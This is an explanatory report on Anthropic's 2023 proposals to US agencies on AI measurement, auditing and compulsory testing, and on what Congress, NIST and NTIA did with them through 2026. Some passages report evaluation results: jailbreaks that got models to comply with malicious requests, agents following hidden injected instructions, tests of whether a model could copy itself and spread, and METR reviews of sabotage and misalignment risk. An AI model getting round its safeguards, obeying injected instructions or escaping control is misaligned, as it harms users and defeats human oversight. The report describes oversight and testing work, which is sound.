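# Anthropic's 2023 policy asks on AI measurement and accountability, and what became of them

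## What Anthropic asked for in April and June 2023

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text and produce text. In 2023 Anthropic made two sets of proposals to the US government. In April it asked Congress to fund work on measuring what AI systems can do. In June it proposed a much wider programme, including compulsory testing before release and a confidential government register of the largest models in training.

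Both sets of requests concerned agencies of the Department of Commerce. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its main guidance on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is voluntary. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In April 2023 it asked for public comment on how to hold AI developers accountable for their systems. Neither agency could order a company to test a model or withhold one from release.

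### The April memo

NIST depends on Congress for its budget. Each year the president sends Congress a request stating how much the administration wants each agency to receive. An authorisation is a law that permits spending, often up to a stated limit, but provides no money. Congress provides the money through an appropriation, a law that funds an agency for a fiscal year (FY). A fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year in which it ends. Congress may appropriate more or less than the president requested. It may also add an earmark, which is money for a named outside project. An earmark counts towards the agency's budget, but the agency cannot use it for its own work, so NIST's total budget can grow even when funding for its own programmes does not.

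Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) is a short memo to the House and Senate subcommittees that draft NIST's funding. It asks for $15 million more for NIST's AI programmes in FY2024 than in FY2023, and for 22 more posts. NIST had already requested $5 million of the money and, by Anthropic's estimate, 11 of the posts, so Anthropic was urging Congress to go about $10 million and 11 posts beyond the president's request. The 22 posts would double NIST's AI staff, which implies that only about 22 people there were then working on AI.

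Anthropic based the memo on a comparison of past requests with what Congress gave. It found that the FY2020 request was the last one Congress met in full, in money and apparently in posts too (NIST added 12 at the start of 2021). Staffing levelled off from the start of 2022, and funding stagnated between FY2022 and FY2023. The administration's requests had also shrunk, from an extra $25 million for AI at NIST for FY2021 to an extra $5 million for FY2024. Anthropic acknowledged that these figures are approximate because NIST's budget documents combine AI with other programmes in some years.

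*An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), Anthropic's 20 April post accompanying the memo, argued that regulation cannot work without measurement. Enforcing a rule against unsafe models requires a way to tell which models are unsafe, and the field had no agreed methods for doing so. Developers could not reliably predict what an open-ended system would do, and some risks came to light only after release. Other proposals that spring included a new federal regulator, multinational legislation and a temporary pause in AI development. Anthropic saw merit in them but called its own idea "shovel ready", since NIST had worked on AI measurement for years and needed only more resources. Anthropic described evaluation as one part of a "portfolio approach" that also included audits and legislation, and within two months it was asking for binding duties, before any of the new funding could have reached NIST.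 This is some evidence against the sceptical view that putting measurement first was a way to delay regulation.

The memo lists the work the money would fund. NIST would catalogue the evaluations that industry and academia already used, check whether they were scientifically valid, and design new ones to fill the gaps. (An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves.) NIST would also write standards for finding vulnerabilities in open-ended systems and for disclosing information about them, work with allies on international standards, and keep the Risk Management Framework up to date.

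Anthropic's most concrete request was for a central testbed where developers could choose to have NIST test a language model before release and compare it with the best rival models. Anthropic took the idea from NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. Companies submit their software to that programme, and NIST runs it all on the same images and publishes the error rates. NIST has tested privately developed systems in this way since 2002, according to *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), and the results have revealed faults common to many products, such as accuracy that differs by race or gender. Anthropic saw the programme as proof that public testing can both improve safety and spur competition.

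Language models are harder to test than face recognition because a chatbot can answer well or badly in countless ways, while two photographs either show the same person or do not. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, submitted to NTIA two months later, illustrates the difficulty. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a test of social bias, took seven doctoral students and a professor about two and a half person-years of work, and developers still had no working public version to run. Stanford's HELM project put many models through the same tests, but models respond best to different styles of prompt, so identical questions do not guarantee a fair comparison. NIST would have had to do a good deal of research before it could run a language-model version of its face test, which is perhaps the best argument for the extra staff.

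In an interview with the technology news site VentureBeat, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued for quick action. "Here's a thing we could do today that doesn't require anything too wild," he said. He thought 2023 was the year to be ambitious because most policymakers had only just started to pay attention to AI. He admitted that it was "a little weird" for a company building these models to propose such measures, and took that as a sign that time was short. His main worry was that without public money, industry alone would drive evaluation, because industry was doing the spending.

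### The June comment

NTIA had opened its inquiry on 13 April, a week before Anthropic published the memo. In NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) the agency sought views on "assurance", meaning reliable evidence for outsiders that an AI system is legal, effective and safe. Financial audits do a similar job for a company's accounts. By the time the inquiry closed in June, NTIA (2023) had roughly 1,447 comments. Anthropic's ran to 21 pages and opened with seven headline asks:

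1. Fund research into better evaluations, require companies to disclose their evaluation methods and results (not necessarily in public), and in the long term have agencies such as NIST set standards for the industry.
2. Match oversight to what a model can do. Government would help to develop tests for dangerous capabilities such as deception and autonomy, and research would establish a risk threshold. A developer whose model crossed the threshold without adequate safeguards would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.
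3. Require pre-registration of large training runs. A training run is the long computation that produces a new model, and pre-registration means telling the government about it, in confidence, before it starts.
4. Empower third-party auditors, organisations independent of the developer that examine its models or safety claims. They would need technical skill, strong security and methods light enough not to harm US competitiveness.
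5. Make external red teaming a condition of release. Red teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model fail or do harm, in order to find its weaknesses. Almost everyone with the skill worked inside AI companies, so good outside options would have to come first.
6. Pay for research on interpretability, the effort to work out how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, but do not yet require interpretable models, because no developer could comply.
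7. Issue guidance on antitrust law, so that competitors know how far they may cooperate on safety.

The testbed Anthropic proposed in April was to be voluntary. In June the company wanted disclosure, registration and red teaming to be compulsory, and it suggested NIST as a possible central red-teaming body. It also repeated its April request for NIST funding and added support for the National AI Research Resource, a plan for shared computing that would let universities and civil society work on models they could not otherwise afford to build.

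Several of the most specific proposals appear only in the body of the comment. Anthropic suggested that a "plausible bar for now" for pre-registration was a run using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. A registration could state the model's type and size, the total computing power, the expected completion date and the names of the responsible team members. It could also include a safety plan with a risk assessment, and the procedures for monitoring and stopping the run. The government would have to keep all this secret and guard it against theft and espionage, though a developer's promise to register could be public.

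Anthropic also suggested, more tentatively, options that imply a far more intrusive regime than its main asks. It wrote that government "could also explore" a registry that tracks the transfer and use of cutting-edge AI chips, so that regulators could check whether developers were following safety standards. It listed other possibilities, including remote or on-site monitoring, enforcement against developers who did not comply, and tracking of exports of the most capable models' code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

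The comment is inconsistent about computing power. Anthropic criticised proposals to regulate models by size or compute, arguing that such thresholds go out of date quickly and catch too much or too little. It preferred to test for dangerous abilities directly, such as whether a model can copy itself onto the internet and earn money, or design weapons. Yet it used 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for registration and as grounds for a fresh audit. It argued that good capability tests did not exist yet, so compute would have to serve as a rough proxy for now. That argument works for audits, which could switch to capability tests once they existed, but less well for registration. A developer has to register before training, when there is no finished model to test and planned compute is one of the few things it already knows. The registration rule would probably still need some measure of compute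 however good the tests became.

Anthropic argued that auditors need more than ordinary customer access. A model can often do new and complex tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of specialised data, so an auditor who cannot fine-tune may miss what the model is capable of and what a malicious user could turn it into. Handing over the weights would solve this but risk a leak. Anthropic proposed a fine-tuning interface that lets auditors retrain the model without seeing the weights. It was building one for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had been testing since November 2022 whether Anthropic's model could "survive and spread" on its own. Anthropic acknowledged that the auditors still relied heavily on the company's own staff, which creates a conflict of interest. It proposed staff exchanges between companies and auditors as a partial remedy, with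 safeguards against the conflicts those exchanges would create.

Anthropic also wrote that whistleblower protections "could prove crucial" once auditing rules were in place. It envisioned employees exhausting robust internal procedures before reporting serious violations to a government authority.

Most people who read about the proposals probably read the blog version, Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability*, which reproduces the seven asks with small edits. "Require pre-registration" became "Establish pre-registration", and the "top-down" set of industry standards became a set of standards. The blog drops the warning against mandates from the interpretability heading but keeps it in the text below. These edits mostly soften the tone and don't deserve much weight. The filing also uses "establish" in its detailed points under pre-registration, and the blog still has "mandate" for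 red teaming and "mandated" for disclosure. The larger difference is that the blog leaves out the 10^26 threshold, the chip registry, fine-tuning access and whistleblower protection.

### NTIA's answer

NTIA replied on 27 March 2024 by announcing a report whose principal author was Ellen Goodman (NTIA, 2024). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already required developers of the most capable models to report to the government. The report added eight recommendations, all of them advice to the rest of the government.

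NTIA agreed with Anthropic most closely on funding and outside scrutiny. According to Goodman, it wanted more federal research on testing and evaluation, guidelines for audits and auditors, and prizes, bounties and research support for independent evaluators and red teams. It also wanted Congress to establish and fund the National AI Research Resource. Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024) reported that NTIA also called for funding the AI Safety Institute, the new testing body at NIST.

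NTIA came close to Anthropic's position on compulsory testing but judged risk differently. It said agencies should require independent evaluation of high-risk systems in some circumstances, including before release for certain systems, and should seek new legal powers where they lacked them. Anthropic had wanted to judge risk by the model's abilities, but NTIA judged it largely by how and where people use a system. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, told reporters that high risk would look different in each sector. NTIA was also softer on disclosure. It said agencies should work with companies and others on standard formats, and that legislation might speed this up but was not necessary.

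None of the eight recommendations covers a register of training runs, antitrust guidance, whistleblowers or interpretability research. NTIA did suggest registries of high-risk deployments, harmful incidents and audits, but these all come after a model exists. In the body of the report, Goodman mentions large training runs as an example of what companies might disclose to government in confidence. NTIA's suggested audit checklist does include whether a system is interpretable enough for people to question its outputs, which is close to the kind of demand that Anthropic had called infeasible.

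NTIA cites Anthropic's comment in at least eight footnotes. Two are about compulsory red teaming, two about the shortage of red-teaming talent outside the companies, and two about model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's purpose, performance and limits. The other two cover confidential reporting of training runs and sharing sensitive details with trusted auditors. That is a fair amount of attention for one of about 175 comments from organisations, but weak evidence of influence. The footnote on training runs also cites Microsoft and the Center for AI Safety, which both went further than Anthropic. Microsoft wanted licences for the most powerful models, and the Center for AI Safety wanted certification before release.

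Since NTIA could only advise, the outcome depended on Congress, the White House, other agencies and, later, the states. The rest of this report uses five labels for what happened to each ask. An ask is *adopted* if a government did as Anthropic asked, *funded* if a government paid for it, *changed* if a government did it in another form, and *reversed* if a government did it and then undid it. It is *dropped* if Anthropic no longer asks for it. The labels can overlap, because a government may act on an ask that Anthropic has since dropped.

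## Money and staff for NIST, interpretability research and shared computing

Congress did not give NIST the extra $15 million for FY2024, and a year later it did not fund a much larger request. In January 2026 it told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI. That is roughly what Anthropic had asked for in 2023, but it came two years late, and NIST had to take the money from a shrinking laboratory budget.

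### The $15 million, year by year

Anthropic asked for an increase over NIST's FY2023 AI funding, an estimated $35 million, which put its target at about $50 million. AI Business' *Google-backed Anthropic Calls for More Public Funding for AI Standards* reported that the administration's FY2024 budget request included just under $40 million for AI at NIST. Subtracting the $5 million increase in that request leaves about $35 million for FY2023. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) supports this estimate. It lists an AI base of $35.0 million and 28 posts, calculated from FY2023 funding because Congress had not yet passed the FY2024 budget. The base may include an allowance for inflation, in which case the FY2023 figure was nearer $34 million.

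The laboratory figures in the table exclude earmarks. They come from two presentations by NIST officials, both titled *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024; Gates and Szakal, 2026).

| Fiscal year | President's request | What Congress provided for AI | NIST laboratory programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | about $35 million | $890.5 million |
| 2024 | $5 million more for AI | no new money; up to $10 million of existing funds for the AI Safety Institute | $857.2 million |
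| 2025 | $47.7 million more for AI | FY2024 levels continued | $857.2 million |
| 2026 | $150 million less for research and standards | at least $55 million, with up to $10 million for CAISI | $843.9 million |
| 2027 | $17 million more for CAISI | undecided | $729.2 million requested; $725.4 million in the House version |

FedScoop reported that the FY2024 law included up to $10 million to establish the AI Safety Institute, two-thirds of the amount Anthropic wanted. But Szakal described the sum as a "reprogramming" of NIST's base funding, which Congress had just cut by $33 million. NIST's AI spending may have reached $45 million if the $10 million came from work outside AI, but the rise was smaller if some of it came from existing AI projects.

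In the same year, Congress increased earmarks for outside projects in NIST's research account from $62.5 million to $222.8 million. Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024) reported that the earmarks paid for things like academic research centres and university equipment.

For FY2025, NIST requested 44 more staff positions and another $47.7 million for AI, over three times Anthropic's figure. The money would have expanded the new institute and started work on the testing infrastructure Anthropic had called for. NIST expected to evaluate three AI benchmarks on new testbeds in 2025 and 12 in 2029 if Congress funded the request, and none in any year otherwise. Congress never passed a normal budget for that year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*,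 a full-year stopgap law kept most accounts at FY2024 levels, minus the earmarks. NIST's laboratories got the same $857.2 million as the year before.

Anthropic was still asking for NIST funding in May 2025, when it signed Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025), which called full funding of NIST's AI work "an urgent priority". The other signatories included Carnegie Mellon University and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The Trump administration, meanwhile, proposed to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million.

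Congress had still not settled the FY2026 budget at the end of 2025, so the request remained unmet more than two and a half years after the memo. The House passed a compromise on 8 January 2026 by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate passed it a week later. President Trump signed it on 23 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

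The AI figures are in the explanatory statement that accompanies the law. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes it as giving "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million for work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. Because the $10 million is only a maximum, NIST could have met both conditions while giving CAISI very little. Section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the statement the standing of a formal agreement between the two chambers on how agencies allocate the money.

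### Did Congress meet the request?

Inflation removes most of the difference between $55 million and the $50 million Anthropic asked for. NIST's own budget requests allowed for price rises of about 4 percent in FY2024 and 3 percent in FY2025. At similar rates, matching the value of Anthropic's $50 million would have taken between $53 million and $55 million by FY2026, depending on whether the starting point is FY2023 or FY2024 prices.

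It is also unclear whether the two totals count the same work. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Submission to Congress* (2023) grouped AI with quantum engineering, biotechnology and advanced communications in one item of $137.9 million and 261 posts. NIST gave AI a separate line the next year, and the FY2026 minimum covers AI "research and measurement science", which may be broader still. NIST could meet part of such a minimum by counting existing projects as AI.

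Between FY2023 and FY2026, NIST's laboratory funding fell by about $47 million. If AI spending rose by $20 million in that time, the laboratories' other work lost about $67 million, or 8 percent, before inflation. Anthropic had asked Congress for an ambitious investment in NIST, but Congress protected AI spending while cutting the agency overall. I'd count the request as funded, though NIST as a whole had less research capacity in FY2026 than when Anthropic made it.

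According to Gates and Szakal, NIST had $1.184 billion for FY26 without earmarks, and its laboratories had $843.9 million, $13 million less than the year before. The congressional summaries gave a very different impression. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights* announced $1.85 billion for NIST to maintain US leadership in fields such as AI and quantum science, and its *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary* described $1.25 billion of that as money for research advances. About $663 million of the total was earmarks, with $405 million in the research account and $258 million for construction.

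Earmarks can also make cuts look larger than they are. The White House's Office of Management and Budget presented its FY2027 proposal as a $993 million reduction at NIST, but two-thirds of that comes from dropping the FY2026 earmarks. NIST's own funding would fall by $330 million, more than half of it from ending a programme that helps small manufacturers.

### The FY2027 budget

The FY2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. Gates and Szakal list the intended work as testing commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, studying leading Chinese models, and tracking AI progress. The same request would cut laboratory programmes by $115 million. The administration wanted more AI testing while wanting less of nearly everything else at NIST, which suggests that the case Anthropic made in 2023 still had support after the change of president.

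The House version gives the laboratories slightly less than the president requested and adds $275 million of earmarks to bring the research account to exactly $1 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee supports at NIST and its sister agencies.

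Neither version is law. A temporary law funds the government until 11 December 2026, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another extension into February or March was the most likely outcome. Extensions normally hold agencies at existing funding levels, so CAISI's increase will probably wait unless Congress makes an exception.

A separate House bill of June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year for the institute. A member proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it. If the bill passes, Congress will still have to appropriate the money.

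### The 22 posts

The request for staff is harder to trace than the request for money. NIST's FY2024 submission asked for 43 posts across four fields and split the money equally between the fields. Anthropic seems to have divided 43 by four to estimate that NIST had already requested 11 AI posts, but the list of planned hires included only four computer scientists. Anthropic also said that 22 posts would double the AI staff, which was a slight overstatement if NIST's later count of 28 is right.

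By either count, meeting the request would have given NIST 44 to 50 AI posts. NIST's FY2025 request would have raised that number to 72, but Congress did not fund it. After the FY2024 cut, NIST froze hiring and reduced its numbers of students and postdoctoral researchers, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2024). Laurie Locascio, NIST's director at the time, told Congress, "We can do more with more" (Nextgov, *NIST’s emerging tech work will be ‘very difficult’ without sustained funding*, 2024). In 2025, the Trump administration cut the federal workforce.

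There is no good evidence that NIST ever gained the 22 posts. The $55 million does not show that it did, because NIST can spend far more on AI without hiring many people. Its AI money mostly goes on things other than salaries. A base of $35 million for 28 posts is $1.25 million per post, while the computer scientists NIST hoped to hire in FY2025 would have earned between about $99,000 and $164,000.

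ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) put the US institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, more than the FY2026 minimum for all of NIST's AI work. The $28 million request would bring the US institute to about a third of the British level, and only the withdrawn $100 million amendment would have raised it above that level.

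### The institute's names, directors and reporting line

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023, after Anthropic wrote its memo. NIST described the institute's job as building the science needed for safe AI, including tests for dangerous capabilities, which covered much of what Anthropic had wanted NIST to do. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, dropping "safety" from the title. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

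Its leadership changed even faster. In April 2026 the administration hired a director, Collin Burns (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va*, 2026), who was gone in under a week. ABC News reported that he was fired. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned without public explanation in July, after three months. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November the institute still had no permanent director, and it had stopped publishing its research.

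By then its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited by ABC News. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings on cyberattacks or biological weapons, perhaps to please the technology industry. Supporters reply that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money.

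On the evidence so far, the critics have the better argument. The proposal to raise the budget to $28 million came months before the reports of the new arrangement, so the institute did not need the arrangement to win the administration's support. The public testing Anthropic proposed is useful only if people believe the results, so independence matters a great deal. On the other hand, the institute has always belonged to a department whose head answers to the president, and informal reporting may change little in practice. A permanent director and regular publication would make interference easier to spot.

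### Interpretability research and shared computing

Anthropic's June comment asked for federal money for interpretability research, and the government has provided some. In 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic research, gave Northeastern University $9 million for a project that lets outside researchers study the inner workings of large models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with help from CAISI and the NSF, but the plan itself provided no money. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's emphasis on safety testing and said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's own advice to the White House.

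The NSF runs the National AI Research Resource as a pilot that gives researchers access to computing, data and models. The National Law Review reported that the Biden administration requested $30 million for the pilot in FY2025, and Congress provided $30 million in FY2026, according to Federal Budget IQ. The federal task force that designed the full resource estimated in 2023 that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $400 million a year. The FY2026 funding is about 7 percent of that annual amount. It helps some university groups, but it is far too little for them to build models like those of the leading companies, which Anthropic had hoped they could do.

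## Evaluations, outside auditors and compulsory testing before release

NIST has done much of the research that Anthropic's memo described, but it never built the central testbed. Outside auditors had far better access to Anthropic in late 2026 than in 2023, mainly because the company chose to grant it. No federal law requires outside testing before release.

### Evaluations and standards from NIST

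In the memo, Anthropic asked NIST to keep its AI Risk Management Framework up to date. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. Like the framework, the profile is voluntary. It covers 12 risks, including false statements and help with making weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions in response.

NIST also launched two evaluation programmes in spring 2024. Of the two, NIST GenAI is more like the face recognition test that Anthropic wanted to copy. Some outside teams enter systems that write short summaries, others enter systems designed to tell those summaries from human writing, and NIST scores everyone on the same material. But the pilot measured only whether AI text could pass as human, not the dangerous abilities that worried Anthropic.

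The other programme, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), tests whole applications. NIST checks how an application behaves in planned tests, red teamers try to make it break its rules, and ordinary people then use it under realistic conditions. In one pilot task, an assistant had to discuss television series without spoilers. ARIA judges a system by what happens when people use it, which is closer to NTIA's idea of risk than to Anthropic's.

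Anthropic had also wanted NIST to check whether existing evaluations were scientifically sound. In January 2026 CAISI published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, covering how to choose one, run it and report the results. According to NIST, another publication argues that evaluators get more valid results if they explicitly adopt a statistical model for the analysis. A score on a few hundred questions is only an estimate of how a model would do on similar ones, but developers often report it as if it were exact.

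The memo's request for work with allies also produced results. The US institute founded an international network of government bodies in November 2024, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations. All of this is useful groundwork, but developers don't have to follow any of it.

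CAISI's reports on Chinese models are the closest to the public comparisons Anthropic had in mind. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

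The security results were more lopsided. When CAISI's testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The testers also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents were working on. Agents running on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow them as agents using the leading American models.

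As in the proposed testbed, CAISI runs the same tests on rival models and publishes the results. But DeepSeek did not volunteer. CAISI could test its models because anyone can download them, and it included the American models mainly for comparison. The Commerce Department then presented the results as proof of American superiority. Companies enter NIST's face recognition test because they expect NIST to be impartial, and that trust will be harder to earn for a programme that exists partly to expose foreign rivals. The request for government evaluations had therefore been changed rather than adopted by the end of 2025, and that is still the case.

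### The pause in public reports

In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* took this from a Wall Street Journal story that cited unnamed sources, and described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. The order, dated 2 June, gives tasks to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. None of them oversees CAISI, which fits the account of a fight over who should do the reviews. The official reason is less convincing, because setting up new reviews does not obviously require an agency to withhold finished reviews.

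The clearest objection from Congress came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, who raised the reported halt in a letter of 26 June to the national cyber director and the head of the White House science office (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The accompanying press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), stressed CAISI's role in finding weaknesses in Chinese models.

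The pause was either partial or temporary. ABC News reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, but NIST lists June and August assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It also lists a new draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, with comments open until February 2027. Reports on Chinese models don't hurt American developers, so regular reports on the leading American models would be better evidence that the institute can publish freely.

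### Outside auditors

The federal government did little to create the kind of auditors Anthropic had called for, and at the end of 2025 it had no system for licensing them. Most of the progress came through one non-profit. The Alignment Research Center reported in March 2023 that Claude did not appear able to survive and spread on its own. Its testing team became a separate organisation, METR, later that year. METR has since cautioned that the early work was not an audit, because it was done under non-disclosure agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needs.

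By late 2025 METR was also checking Anthropic's written arguments about risk. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own.

The next year's reviews were more critical. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged later, including METR's own tests.

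In October three METR researchers examined whether Anthropic's models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training, so it offers little reassurance about future models, which will be more capable. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

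The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not compare its claims with the records behind them. The internal report included examples missing from the public version, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

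Five days before the October review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Letting auditors use internal systems themselves directly addresses Anthropic's 2023 concern that they depended too heavily on its staff.

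In November METR published its first findings from this deeper access, which had given it much better information than it had for its October verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which left readers with less of it to judge the November verdict by. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its overall conclusions freely and describe in general terms what it had left out.

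Auditors can already catch ordinary errors and weak reasoning, even if they cannot certify that a model is safe. METR's finding about the miscounted survey answer, for example, did not depend on a mature science of AI risk. Some researchers still doubt that auditing can work yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. She wants the evidence itself to be more open, a point that applies well to the November redactions.

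### The voluntary tests of 2024

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on research into risks and ways to reduce them. The agreements gave the institute no power to delay a release.

The institute and its British counterpart soon jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and for the strength of its safeguards. In one set of tasks, Claude had to improve another machine-learning model and was scored from 0 percent (no improvement) to 100 percent (the best that humans had managed). It averaged 57 percent, against 48 percent for the best of the models it was compared with. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks, and in most cases Claude gave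 answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the two institutes published their findings on 19 November. By then the public had been using a model with known jailbreaks for four weeks. The institutes said their findings were not a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

The mandate Anthropic requested in 2023 would have applied to every developer of such models, including those unwilling to cooperate. But it might not have kept this version of Claude off the market. Anthropic had not said that a model must pass its red teaming, and it had requested the duty to halt an unsafe deployment separately, so compulsory testing alone would mostly have produced information.

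Voluntary testing also depends on the goodwill of whoever is in office. CAISI later reached testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the details from its website without explanation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the American system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes.

### Anthropic's position since 2023

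In March 2024 Anthropic published a post calling third-party testing "a key ingredient of AI policy". The company wanted a testing system for the largest models, with government handling the tests that bear on national security. It had taken broadly the same position in its June 2023 comment.

Under SB 1047, a California bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow safety plans and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill only with amendments. It objected to the state enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred, and preferred to hold companies liable if their plans failed and a catastrophe followed. Legislators made many of the changes. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its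 drawbacks, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

The July objection is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had told NTIA. A rule that makes red teaming a condition of release is by definition enforced before harm occurs. Anthropic thought the science of AI safety was too young for officials to prescribe good practice. That is a reasonable concern, but the science was even younger in June 2023, when Anthropic responded to the problem by saying that capable outside testers had to come first. After the veto, several state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

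By March 2025 Anthropic's support for compulsory testing had become conditional. In its submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that developers should have to test their systems for critical national security risks if there was evidence of such risks. Because government first needed the capacity to produce and weigh that evidence, Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop national security evaluations with developers, and provide classified computing for the tests. It also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic seems to have thought this was not yet enough evidence for a mandate.

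Anthropic called for binding tests again in a policy framework in June 2026. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

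Critics focused on what would happen after a bad result. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the main bill already before Congress and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Mowshowitz (2026) was less harsh in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thought the draft was stronger than the rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no bill, because it would override so much state law.

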